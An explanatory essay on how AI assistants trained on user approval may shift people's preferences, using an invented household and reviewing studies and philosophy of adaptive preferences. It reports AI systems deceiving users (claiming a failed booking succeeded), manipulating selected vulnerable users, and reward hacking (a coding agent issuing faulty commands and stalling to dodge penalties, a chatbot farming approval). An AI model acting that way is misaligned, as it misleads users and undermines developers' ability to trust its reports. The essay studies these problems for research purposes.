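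All eight objectives have flaws, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that no neat solution exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do so. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a compromise that allows some influence but caps both the total over a period and the amount at any one step.

### What trained systems did in early experiments

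An incentive matters in practice only if training finds behaviour that exploits it. The first evidence came from recommender systems, including the simulation by Jiang and colleagues in which shifting users' interests was associated with more clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites further experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which recommenders had incentives to influence people in harmful ways. According to Carroll and colleagues, it was still unclear in 2024 whether commercial recommenders discover such strategies.

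Williams and colleagues then tested language models. Over several rounds, they had one model play users who rated replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more replies like those rated thumbs-up. Llama had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tests, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

In one test, users asked the model to book a ticket to New York and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The false report changes what a user believes for an hour or two, but not whether they want to go.

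Another test is closer to the takeaway example, because early influence led to better ratings later. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. But Williams and colleagues had programmed the users to enjoy themselves, and acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

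Researchers also tested what happens if only a few users reward bad behaviour. In simulated therapy conversations, 2 per cent of users gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged a harmful desire, while the others preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from their descriptions and encourage only them. Training on many people's ratings therefore does not fully prevent this behaviour, because a model can behave differently with different people.

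Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some tests. In the booking test, though, the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of talking users out of the trip. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

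These experiments are good evidence that training can find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, at least when the weaknesses are this obvious. They are weaker evidence about long-term preference change. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, so a better method might have given a different result.

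### Evidence from real users in 2025 and 2026

Later studies replaced simulated users with real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to replies. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one, and combined its predictions with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the ordinary one, and a version trained less heavily on them received 9.7 per cent more.

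The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers pushed the training too far, it began to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when they closed a conversation warmly, so the chatbot could earn a heart with a loving goodbye without improving the conversation. The trial shows that a company can train a chatbot to win more approval from real people, but nobody measured those people's preferences before and after, so we can't tell whether they changed.

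*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to a personalised assistant. In 2023, volunteers rated replies from various chatbots. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's ratings together, and the third on the same ratings with separate adjustments for each person. The fourth received a written description of the user.

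Both models trained on ratings were half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale than the other two, and more inclined to present themselves as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with either trait. After controlling for reply length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with about 2 more points out of 100 in a participant's rating. Specific, concrete answers were associated with an increase more than twice as large, so flattery explains only a small part of the models' appeal. Still, the same training made the models both more useful and more flattering.

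Records of ordinary use suggest a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

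Training on those ratings could therefore reward the harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave higher scores to the replies with greater potential for harm. The researchers add that some users may want to defer to an assistant, in which case the high ratings reflect a real preference. They measured mostly the potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what users did afterwards.

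Together, the real-user studies are strong evidence that training on approval favours whatever wins approval, whether or not it serves people well. But none of them tests whether a system would accept lower ratings now because changed users will give higher ones later, which the takeaway example depends on.

### Reasons for doubt

Most household assistants probably have little incentive to change any one family. The theorem concerns a system scored on the same people's satisfaction over a long period, and companies generally don't train assistants that way. For example, strangers review Alexa's replies for Amazon, and changing the Marshes' tastes could not affect those reviewers' judgements. If training on such judgements rewards influencing anyone, it is the reviewers, for instance by sounding more confident than the facts justify.

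Human ratings still play a central role in modern training, according to Sharma and colleagues, but developers now often add artificial examples based on written principles for how the model should behave. Training on these examples doesn't depend on whether a family was pleased.

Companies usually personalise an assistant by giving it notes about the user, without retraining it on that user's ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that, after a full conversation, people rated a model trained on their own ratings only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one trained on everyone's. A company would have to maintain separate adjustments for every household to get that gain. People rated the model given notes even lower than one with no personalisation, mainly because its replies were shorter.

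The participants' preferences also seemed stable. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who used language models daily rose from 5 to 32 per cent. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence against sweeping change, but people may agree with their own old statements out of politeness or habit. The statements also covered only how a chatbot should behave, not everyday preferences such as what to have for dinner. The share asking for personalised guidance did rise, from 42 to 50 per cent, but without a comparison group, the study can't show whether using AI caused this.

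Training on ratings pooled from many homes protects families best when they respond differently to the same suggestion. If suggesting takeaway raises later ratings in one home and lowers them in another, the effects may cancel out, leaving the assistant no reason to suggest it. This protection fails if most homes respond in the same way, or if the assistant can tell from its notes which homes will respond well. Those notes provide the kind of cue that the models in Williams and colleagues' study used to identify the vulnerable 2 per cent of users.

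### Product choices that would strengthen the incentive

A company could create a stronger incentive by measuring subscription renewals, hours of use or yearly acceptance rates, which all depend on what a family comes to want. Han and colleagues at Meta took a small step in this direction when they chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They warn that retention itself is much harder to predict from individual replies, which may be one reason companies have trained on quicker signals.

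Frequent retraining on live behaviour would also matter, because each new version could build on changes that earlier versions had made. The programming company Cursor already retrains its models this way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a tool on which of its suggestions programmers accept or reject, the same signal the Marshes give about dinner. The tool handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a retrained version of Composer, its coding agent, every five hours.

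Composer found ways to exploit its scoring. When it was likely to fail at a task, it deliberately issued a faulty command, because the engineers were discarding those cases instead of giving them a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the scoring. They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job soon complain. Complaints are a good safeguard against broken commands, but they wouldn't work in the takeaway example, where the family stops complaining after the tenth night.

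Jackson and colleagues plan to learn from longer tasks and to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A household assistant with both features would be closer to the system in the theorem, especially if it also chose which options to present. The Marshes' assistant already suggests dinner every night and keeps notes on how they respond. If its maker began retraining it for each household to maximise the number of suggestions accepted over a year, the training could reward ten nights of unpopular takeaway that made the Marshes more likely to accept later suggestions.

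## When a changed preference is still a sound guide

By the end of the takeaway example, the Marshes want takeaway. They would rate it 9 out of 10 no matter who asked, so the assistant's record of them is correct. Its record of Ellen's taste in music is wrong, because her log suggests that she loves pop when she still wants folk half the time. The assistant helped produce the evidence in both cases. Asking them all what they like would correct only Ellen's record, because the Marshes' answers would match theirs.

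### Two senses of signal corruption

A preference signal can be corrupt because it is an inaccurate record of what people want now, as Ellen's log is. Even an accurate signal can be corrupt if people formed their wants in a way that makes those wants a weaker reason to act on them. An assistant that sees the Marshes accept takeaway may correctly conclude that they want it and also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that giving them more would serve them well.

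Measurement can show whether a family's preference has been misreported. It can also help establish how the family came to want takeaway, which matters when deciding whether that preference should guide the assistant. But which histories count against a preference is an ethical question that measurement can't settle.

People give inconsistent answers even when no assistant has influenced them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came back twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to an identical comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the comparison involved many trade-offs. Some people gradually considered fewer facts about the patients,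 while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change in preference that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but choices alone seldom show the cause. Their percentages for kidney allocation may not apply to choosing dinner. Still, if someone accepts curry on Monday and refuses it on Thursday, an engineer should suspect random variation before a change in taste.

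A long run of acceptances rules out most random noise, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should be guided by the preference. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for designing AI agents, points out that repeated acceptance reinforces a default without necessarily showing that it still suits the user. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that once a system can change how strongly people want things, or what they think is feasible, their purchases and hours of use are no longer independent evidence that they are better off.

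*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the worst case, in which long use turns a system's own objectives into its users' preferences. If a grocer paid to have the Marshes' assistant promote ready meals, and the family came to love them, the log would record the grocer's aim as the family's taste.

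### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers debated preferences with doubtful origins long before smart speakers existed. In an old fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, one that people form or change because they believe other options are closed to them.

Elster was criticising utilitarianism, which judges choices by how much welfare they produce, and in particular the version that measures welfare by whether people get what they want. On this view, keeping the fox away from grapes he doesn't want doesn't reduce his welfare. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping him away.

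The same thing could happen in a kitchen. Suppose Ellen gives up slow recipes because the assistant handles them badly, and then decides they were always rather heavy. Her change of mind could help preserve the fault that caused it, because an engineer who sees no demand for slow recipes may not fix how the assistant handles them.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adapt in this way unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasts this with "character planning", in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit what is possible. An example is a keen baker who learns that she has coeliac disease and sets out to love rice and polenta instead.

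Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences threaten autonomy but thinks Elster never explains how they differ from character planning. The difference can't simply be that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, because hunger and tiredness also arise without a conscious decision, and nobody discounts a wish to sleep for that reason.

Colburn proposes that the trouble is covert influence, which can explain a preference only while it stays hidden. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. People who learned about the frames would either find some other reason to want ice cream or disown the craving. Either way, the frames would no longer be the full explanation. Similarly, the fox can't think, "I find these grapes sour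 because I can't reach them," and sincerely go on finding them sour.

This gives designers a practical test of whether an influence would still work if it were explained to the user. If Ellen learned that she had gone off the slow recipes because the assistant kept getting them wrong, she might take out the notebook again. But the test misses some influences. The Marshes know they have eaten ten takeaways in a row, and they still enjoy the eleventh. Colburn allows for such cases, claiming only that a preference must be free of covert influence to be a person's own, not that this is enough.

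Other philosophers think the category of adaptive preferences is misleading. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. The baker's love of polenta supports both arguments, since it is an adaptation and there is nothing wrong with it. The fact that a preference is adaptive is therefore a reason to look into its history, but not a sufficient reason to discount it.

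### Preferences made from reasons and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people usually construct their preferences from their reasons and values, whereas the fox in the fable already wants grapes when the story begins. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another as far as possible, and then chooses.

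At twenty to six, Ellen might think a casserole is better for flavour and for keeping up her mother's cooking, and a stir-fry is better for speed. If Kit has training at half past six, speed matters most. An assistant that stores only "prefers stir-fry" will suggest the wrong meal on Saturday, when speed matters less, although nothing Ellen values has changed.

*Constructive Alignment* makes a similar point by dividing preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and broad values. It would matter more if Ellen stopped caring about cooking for her family than if she stopped making casseroles on Tuesdays. Both papers argue persuasively that a single score hides such differences, but neither tests a method for identifying them from a household's log.

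Other people also help shape a person's preferences. Ellen wants Josie to be happy, and Tan and colleagues would say that this concern is part of what Ellen wants, not a distortion of it. A preference therefore doesn't stop being a sound guide just because someone influenced it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation and calls for a new field of research on how AI systems change preferences.

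*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new value is better. So Ellen and Dev can agree that nobody should trick Kit into becoming a vegetarian, even if they disagree about whether he should be one. If Kit thinks the matter through and gives up meat, an assistant that keeps steering him back to it would wrong him too.

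### Four criteria for a changed preference

One possible criterion is whether the preference would have changed without the assistant. Suppose Dev's new job gets him home at seven, and the family would have turned to quick dinners anyway. Then the assistant has adapted to a change it didn't cause, so its evidence of what the family wants isn't a product of its own influence.

This criterion shows who is responsible for a change, but a want can lack authority whoever is responsible. Even if Kit would have taken up smoking with his friends anyway, his craving is a bad reason to order him cigarettes. *Constructive Alignment* similarly concedes that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention helps to limit manipulation, but isn't enough if that development already involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

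Whether the person is better informed than before also seems to matter. Dev, who dislikes fish, wants Caesar salad until he learns that the dressing contains anchovies. His later preference is the better guide because the earlier one depended on a mistake. Tan and colleagues consider it a partial solution for an assistant to try to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought harder.

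But a person can gain information and still be steered. The assistant might truthfully tell Ellen how much gas a casserole uses, how long the washing-up takes and how much fat is in the dumplings, but tell her nothing against ready meals. She would know more, but her new preference would still reflect somebody's selection of facts. Some changes also have little to do with information. A man who takes up the cello and comes to care about chamber music has not corrected an error, so asking which of his preferences is better informed doesn't settle which one to serve.

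Another option is to tell people what caused the change and ask whether they endorse it. People then judge their own preferences, so no designer has to decide which wants are good. Asking can also reveal failures. In some of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, users had sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". *Constructive Alignment* includes endorsement as a formal limit on how dissatisfied people may be when they look back on a whole period at its end.

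However, the same influence can produce both a preference and the person's endorsement of it. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her that wives should obey. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but wishes she had no such disobedient wants. She would be pleased if her reluctance disappeared, but it may have been the more independent part of her. The limit in *Constructive Alignment* is open to the same objection because it judges the past by the person's final preferences. One of the eight formal objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared shares this weakness.

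The wording of the question can also affect the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Similarly, asking "Are you glad to be spared all that cooking?" encourages people to say yes.

A family could avoid some of this by saying in advance which changes it would welcome. Franklin and colleagues stress that people have preferences about how their own preferences change. Before the assistant arrives, the Marshes might say that they would welcome learning to like more vegetables but not learning to like spending more. The assistant can't have influenced that answer, though after three years the answer may be out of date.

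The last criterion is whether the change came through reasons and experience rather than through narrowed options or pressure. People learn from reasons and experience something about what they now want or no longer want, whereas the fox learned only that he couldn't reach the grapes. A one-sided list of true facts is suspect by the same criterion, because it gives Ellen only some of the relevant reasons.

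The baker's love of polenta is still a sound guide to what to cook for her, even though her options narrowed. Smokers acquire their craving through experience, often with nobody pressing them, but it is a poor guide to what to give them. Most smokers find it hard to stop, whereas the baker could stop liking polenta at any time. Experience seems to give a preference authority only if the person can also change course. Ammann gives weight to this, asking how far the person directed the change and could have slowed or stopped it.

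### The criteria in the Marshes' kitchen

The following cases are invented, and the answers in the table are judgements about them.

| Case | Would have happened anyway? | Better informed? | Endorsed on learning the cause? | Through reasons and experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev learns to love Korean food | Probably not | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| Ellen loses interest in folk after failed requests | No | Only about the device | Doubtful | No |
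| Ellen confides in the assistant instead of Dev | Unclear | In part | Perhaps | In part |
| Josie grows up with the assistant | Depends on the comparison | Yes, like any child | Only by values it helped to form | In part |

Dev had never eaten Korean food until his assistant suggested kimchi stew. He now makes it every fortnight and orders it when he eats out. The assistant probably caused this change, but that is no reason to discount his new preference. Dev knows what the stew tastes like, has many other dinners to choose from, and wouldn't mind learning how the preference began. Even if he discovered that a shop had paid for the suggestion, he could resent the assistant and still have a good reason to want the stew. A rule against assistants causing any change in preferences would have deprived him of it.

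Ellen still likes folk, but suppose that after two years of hearing Phil Collins she loses interest in it and says it was never right for a kitchen. She has learned that the device can't recognise her singers' names, but nothing about their music. Her indifference is close to sour grapes, and is a weak reason to stop offering folk. It would be a stronger reason if she had known about the fault and deliberately explored singers with clearer names, because she would then have been shaping her own taste.

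One easy test would be for the company to fix the fault, and for the assistant to tell Ellen and play her a Shirley Collins song. If her interest comes back, the fault had been suppressing it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have moved on for good reasons or may have got out of the habit. Either way, her refusal now counts for more than it did before, because folk is available to her again.

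Confiding is the hardest case between two adults. Ellen's mother, Jean, has become forgetful, and Ellen talks about it with the assistant late at night instead of with Dev. Shi and colleagues' 28-day trial suggests that people can become more willing to make such a choice within a month. Ellen has good reasons for choosing the assistant. It is available at night, doesn't get upset and keeps the conversation on Jean. She has also found that talking to it helps.

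She knows less about what she may be giving up. Dev doesn't know that she is worried, so he has stopped asking, and the subject gets a little harder to raise each month. She can still talk to him, but that option is becoming less attractive, partly because she doesn't use it.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill isn't a loss of power over one's life unless the skill is needed to see the world accurately, judge by one's own values or act on them. People who have satellite navigation can safely forget how to steer by the stars. But if Ellen values a marriage in which she and her husband talk about things like a sick parent, she needs to be able to have those conversations to act on that value. The researchers also found that the potential for harm was concentrated in subjects such as relationships and lifestyle.

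Ellen's endorsement would help but might not settle the matter. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which AI companions kept people talking longer by making emotional appeals when they said goodbye, and other research in which users mistook some manipulative behaviour for ordinary help. If the assistant made such appeals, Ellen might describe the extra half-hour as kindness. The change in her preference looks better if the assistant helps her work out what to say to Dev, and worse if she comes to want to talk to it instead of him. Counting late-night conversations can't show which is happening.

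The criteria are harder to apply to Josie. They suit an adult whose preferences were settled before something influenced them, but many of Josie's preferences are forming for the first time. She is better informed at eleven than she was at eight, but so is almost every child, so this is little evidence that the assistant has influenced her well. If she approves of her upbringing at twenty, she will be judging it by values the assistant helped form, although adults also judge their parents by values their parents helped form.

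A child doing as she is told isn't a warning sign in itself either. Sharma and colleagues note that children appropriately defer to their parents, and that deference is harmful only if it leads people to false beliefs, to judgements that aren't really theirs or to acts against their own values. That argument supports Ellen and Dev's authority, but it doesn't automatically extend to a device they bought, which may also serve its maker's aims.

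A child can also pick up habits from an assistant indirectly. In TU Delft's *This is how digital voice assistants influence your life*, the philosopher Olya Kudina recalls a friend's three-year-old who was rude to other children in the sandpit. At dinner, the boy's father grew more and more agitated when Alexa couldn't understand his command to dim the lights, and the boy repeated the commands after him. This is a single anecdote, and the boy might have picked up the same manner from hearing his father shout at a dog. But if Kudina is right, the boy changed without anyone persuading or pressuring him, and his parents hadn't noticed where his manner came from.

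In these cases, how the preference changed matters most, and whether it would have changed anyway matters least. A person's endorsement of the change is a valuable check when they have a point of view that didn't come from the influence itself. Dev has one about stew, but Josie mostly doesn't have one about her childhood.

The criteria also needn't be equally strict everywhere. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for endorsement, disclosure, a way to contest or reverse the change, and measures of well-being that don't rely on use. An assistant needs little justification for suggesting kimchi stew again, but a company should want much more evidence before designing an assistant to be someone's main confidant.

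Tan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, not to satisfy the user's preferences as such. They say a good assistant stays uncertain about what people want, admits that some choices are hard, leaves room for values to grow without manipulating them, and respects people other than the user. *Constructive Alignment* adds that a system should keep more options open when it is less sure what a person wants. For Josie, that would mean playing some music she has never asked for, and for Ellen it might mean mentioning that Dev would probably like to know.

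This is better guidance than "maximise acceptances", but people will still disagree about what a good assistant is. One family would call that remark about Dev thoughtful and another would call it meddling. Tan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide this collectively.

### No household starts out untouched

A reader of the research on domestication could object to this whole inquiry. Calling a signal corrupt suggests that it was once pure, but technology has shaped every household's preferences. Jean moved the evening meal to half past five because of the television news. Ellen grew up eating at that hour, and she learned to love slow dishes in a kitchen with a gas cooker and a refrigerator. Earlier machines had partly shaped her tastes before the assistant arrived, so it seems arbitrary to treat those tastes as her real ones.

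Kudina (2021) gives this objection a philosophical basis in *Alexa, who am I?*, arguing that voice assistants, like all technologies, affect how people interpret the world and what they value. People draw on their histories and moral views to make sense of a new device, and revise those views as they do so. This begins before the device arrives, with advertisements, news reports and other people's worries. So if a researcher had interviewed the Marshes a week before the assistant came, it would already have influenced them.

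Siles and colleagues describe the process on Netflix as a cycle with no natural starting point. Personal profiles encourage people to see what they watch as an expression of their individual selves. When Lara complained that her sister's soap operas had polluted her profile, she was judging Netflix's suggestions by an idea of her own taste that Netflix had helped shape.

The objection is right about where preferences come from, and it rules out defining corruption as a departure from a natural state. But a log can still misreport a preference. Ellen loves folk now, however she came to love it, so a log that shows mostly pop misrepresents her taste.

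For authority, the best reply is that comparing two courses of influence doesn't require an untouched starting point. A doctor can compare two diets without finding a patient who has never eaten. *Constructive Alignment* measures influence in this way, as the distance between the preferences expected under one policy and those expected under a baseline policy:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time *t*, π is the assistant's actual behavior, π₀ is the baseline, E is the average over what might happen, and *d* is a measure of distance. The formula applies even if the person had already been influenced at the start.

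Suppose that after three years with an assistant that suggests dinner every night, Ellen wants a dish that is slow to make on 1 evening in 10. She would have wanted one on 3 evenings in 10 with an assistant that mentions dinner only when asked, and on 4 in 10 with no assistant. The induced shift is then 2 evenings in 10 compared with the quieter assistant and 3 in 10 compared with none. Television and gas cookers influenced Ellen in all three cases, so the comparison still shows the effect of the nightly suggestions.

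The reply doesn't determine which baseline to use. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right one depends on the setting, and that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with doing nothing. By that standard, an assistant that changed Josie's interests as much as a good teacher would have, and in the same direction, would show little induced shift. Her parents might prefer to compare it with a childhood of library books and boredom. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, and both are hard to make.

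A distance also doesn't show whether a change is for the worse. The three evenings might be a loss of something Ellen cared about or a release from a duty she had never liked. Somebody has to decide using criteria such as the four above, and that person's own values will have come from a life among machines. Their judgement can still be useful, since people often criticise the customs they grew up with, but this influence is a reason to include people with different histories.

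The baseline can also change, as life without a mobile phone changed for Carol once her friends had them. If most homes come to have assistants, schools, shops and relatives may expect every family to have one. A researcher will still be able to find some families without an assistant, but their lives would then differ from the life the Marshes had before theirs arrived.

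## How an assistant's effect on preferences could be detected

The Marshes' rising acceptance rate could mean that the assistant had learned what they wanted or that they had adapted to it. Better predictions, higher ratings and fewer corrections are ambiguous in the same way, because successfully learning people's preferences and successfully shaping them both produce these results.

The log offers another clue if it records what the assistant suggested as well as what the family did. If the suggestions moved towards the family's early requests, the assistant probably learned. If the suggestions stayed the same and the requests moved towards them, the family adapted. But requests also change when Ellen gives up asking for something or Josie goes back to school, so this comparison can't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

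Ratings can fall while a want grows, so a company that tracks only ratings could see an assistant's appeal fading and miss the growing want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that some people got a warm version that sought a relationship and others got a distant one. People found the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of the warm versions still ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of people grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less.

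A longer log of the same kind doesn't help if people who want different things leave identical logs, as Ellen and Dev did with folk and pop. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any method that sees only such a log will be wrong at least half the time about one of the two people. To do better, a researcher needs a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a justified assumption that rules out one explanation.

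### Predicting a shift from logs

The most developed method for estimating preference shifts from logs relies on assumptions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) aims to let companies predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change its users.

The method represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as another list, *x*. The item's value to that person is *x* · *u*, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The recommender shows a selection of items and the person picks one. The method makes the standard assumption that the probability of picking an item is proportional to e raised to the power β(*x* · *u*), so people pick more valuable items more often. The number β measures how consistently people choose what they value.

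The researchers then train a neural network on logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked. The network estimates each person's next set of preferences. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the researchers check the estimate indirectly, by combining it with the choice formula and testing whether the result predicts the item the person picked next.

To test a new recommender, the researchers have it make suggestions to a simulated user. The network estimates the user's preferences, the formula generates a choice from them, and that choice is added to the history the network uses for its next estimate. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how preferences would change. For people whom an earlier recommender has already influenced, another network infers their starting preferences from their later choices. The researchers can then replay those people's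 history with a different recommender.

Next comes a baseline. Carroll and colleagues run the simulation again with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the result "natural preference shifts". They measure the distance between the two courses as

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(new) − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(random)]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the person chooses at time *t* under the new recommender. The formula compares that item's value under the preferences the new recommender produced with its value under the preferences random suggestions would have produced. If the Marshes rate a takeaway 9 after a month with a new assistant but would have rated it 4 after a month of random suggestions, the takeaway adds 5 to the distance.

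The last step is to train a recommender with a penalty for this distance and for a similar distance from people's starting preferences. With suitable weights, this amounts to scoring each choice by the person's present, starting and random-baseline preferences and adding the three scores. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by present preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by random-baseline preferences |
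|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting almost everybody to the same preferences. Its recommendations had no value when judged by the preferences people started with. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent but kept people much closer to both baselines.

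The researchers obtained those results using the true rules by which the simulated users changed. When they used only what the network had learned from logs, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the network overestimated the sum of the unpenalised recommender's three scores as 7.2, when it was actually 3.4. A company could therefore use such a model to compare two designs, but shouldn't rely on it to predict the size of a shift.

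### What the method assumes about people

Carroll and colleagues had to use simulated users, because checking an estimate of someone's preferences requires knowing their actual preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted the preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy most easily. The researchers also made some preferences more rewarding for a recommender to produce, so that a system optimized for long-term reward would have an incentive to manipulate users. The experiment shows that the method can detect this kind of manipulation, but not how common it is.

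The choice formula matters even more for a household. The estimates held up when the formula was moderately wrong, but larger errors made them worse. The simulated users had to pick something from every selection, whereas real people can stay silent. If Ellen stops asking for folk because the assistant mishears her, an estimate based on the assumption that she picks what she values will wrongly show that she has lost interest. The method can forecast changes in people's preferences only after someone has separated them from changes in how people express those preferences.

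The training data was also unusually helpful because it came from recommenders that chose largely at random. If an assistant has suggested quick dinners for three years, its log contains few slow dishes, so a network trained on that log would have little basis for predicting what Ellen would do if the assistant offered them.

### Random suggestions or no assistant

Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the random recommender as an approximation of having no recommender, but the approximation can be poor. In the earlier takeaway example, ten takeaways permanently change the Marshes' tastes. An assistant that suggests takeaway on a random half of nights would also change their tastes, on about the twentieth night, whereas they would go on cooking if they had no assistant.

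The table applies the penalised objective to this example over 30 nights, with the same three scores for each dinner.

| Tastes used for scoring | Takeaway every night | Cooking every night |
|---|---|---|
| The family's tastes at the time | 220 | 180 |
| Their starting tastes | 120 | 180 |
| Their tastes under random suggestions | 170 | 140 |
| Total with random suggestions as the baseline | 510 | 500 |
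| Total with no assistant as the baseline | 460 | 540 |

When the baseline is random suggestions, the penalised objective still favours takeaway, because random suggestions would also have made the family love takeaway. Using life without an assistant as the baseline reverses the result.

An experiment with real users shows other ways in which random suggestions differ from none. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform that replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with random posts, while 6 million others kept theirs. People who had seen the largest number of hateful posts saw 49 per cent fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10. Random posts gave everyone something close to the average user's feed, which for some people was more hateful than their own.

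Time on the platform also fell by 35 per cent, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps, replacing one personalised feed with another. A family given random dinner suggestions would probably start ignoring them within a week, and might then ask a phone instead.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Parents deciding whether to buy an assistant need a comparison with not having one. An engineer deciding whether to give the assistant a memory needs to compare the assistant with and without one. Random suggestions help researchers find out what people would choose from a wider range, but few families would want to live with them. Researchers should choose the baseline before they see any results, since otherwise a company could pick whichever one made its product look harmless.

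### Tests in real homes

With delayed introduction, a company uses a lottery to decide which half of the families who order an assistant receive it now and which half wait a year. Children grow up and parents change jobs in both groups, so a difference in what the groups want after a year is good evidence of the assistant's effect. But the comparison ends when the waiting families get their assistants, and some of them will buy a rival product before then.

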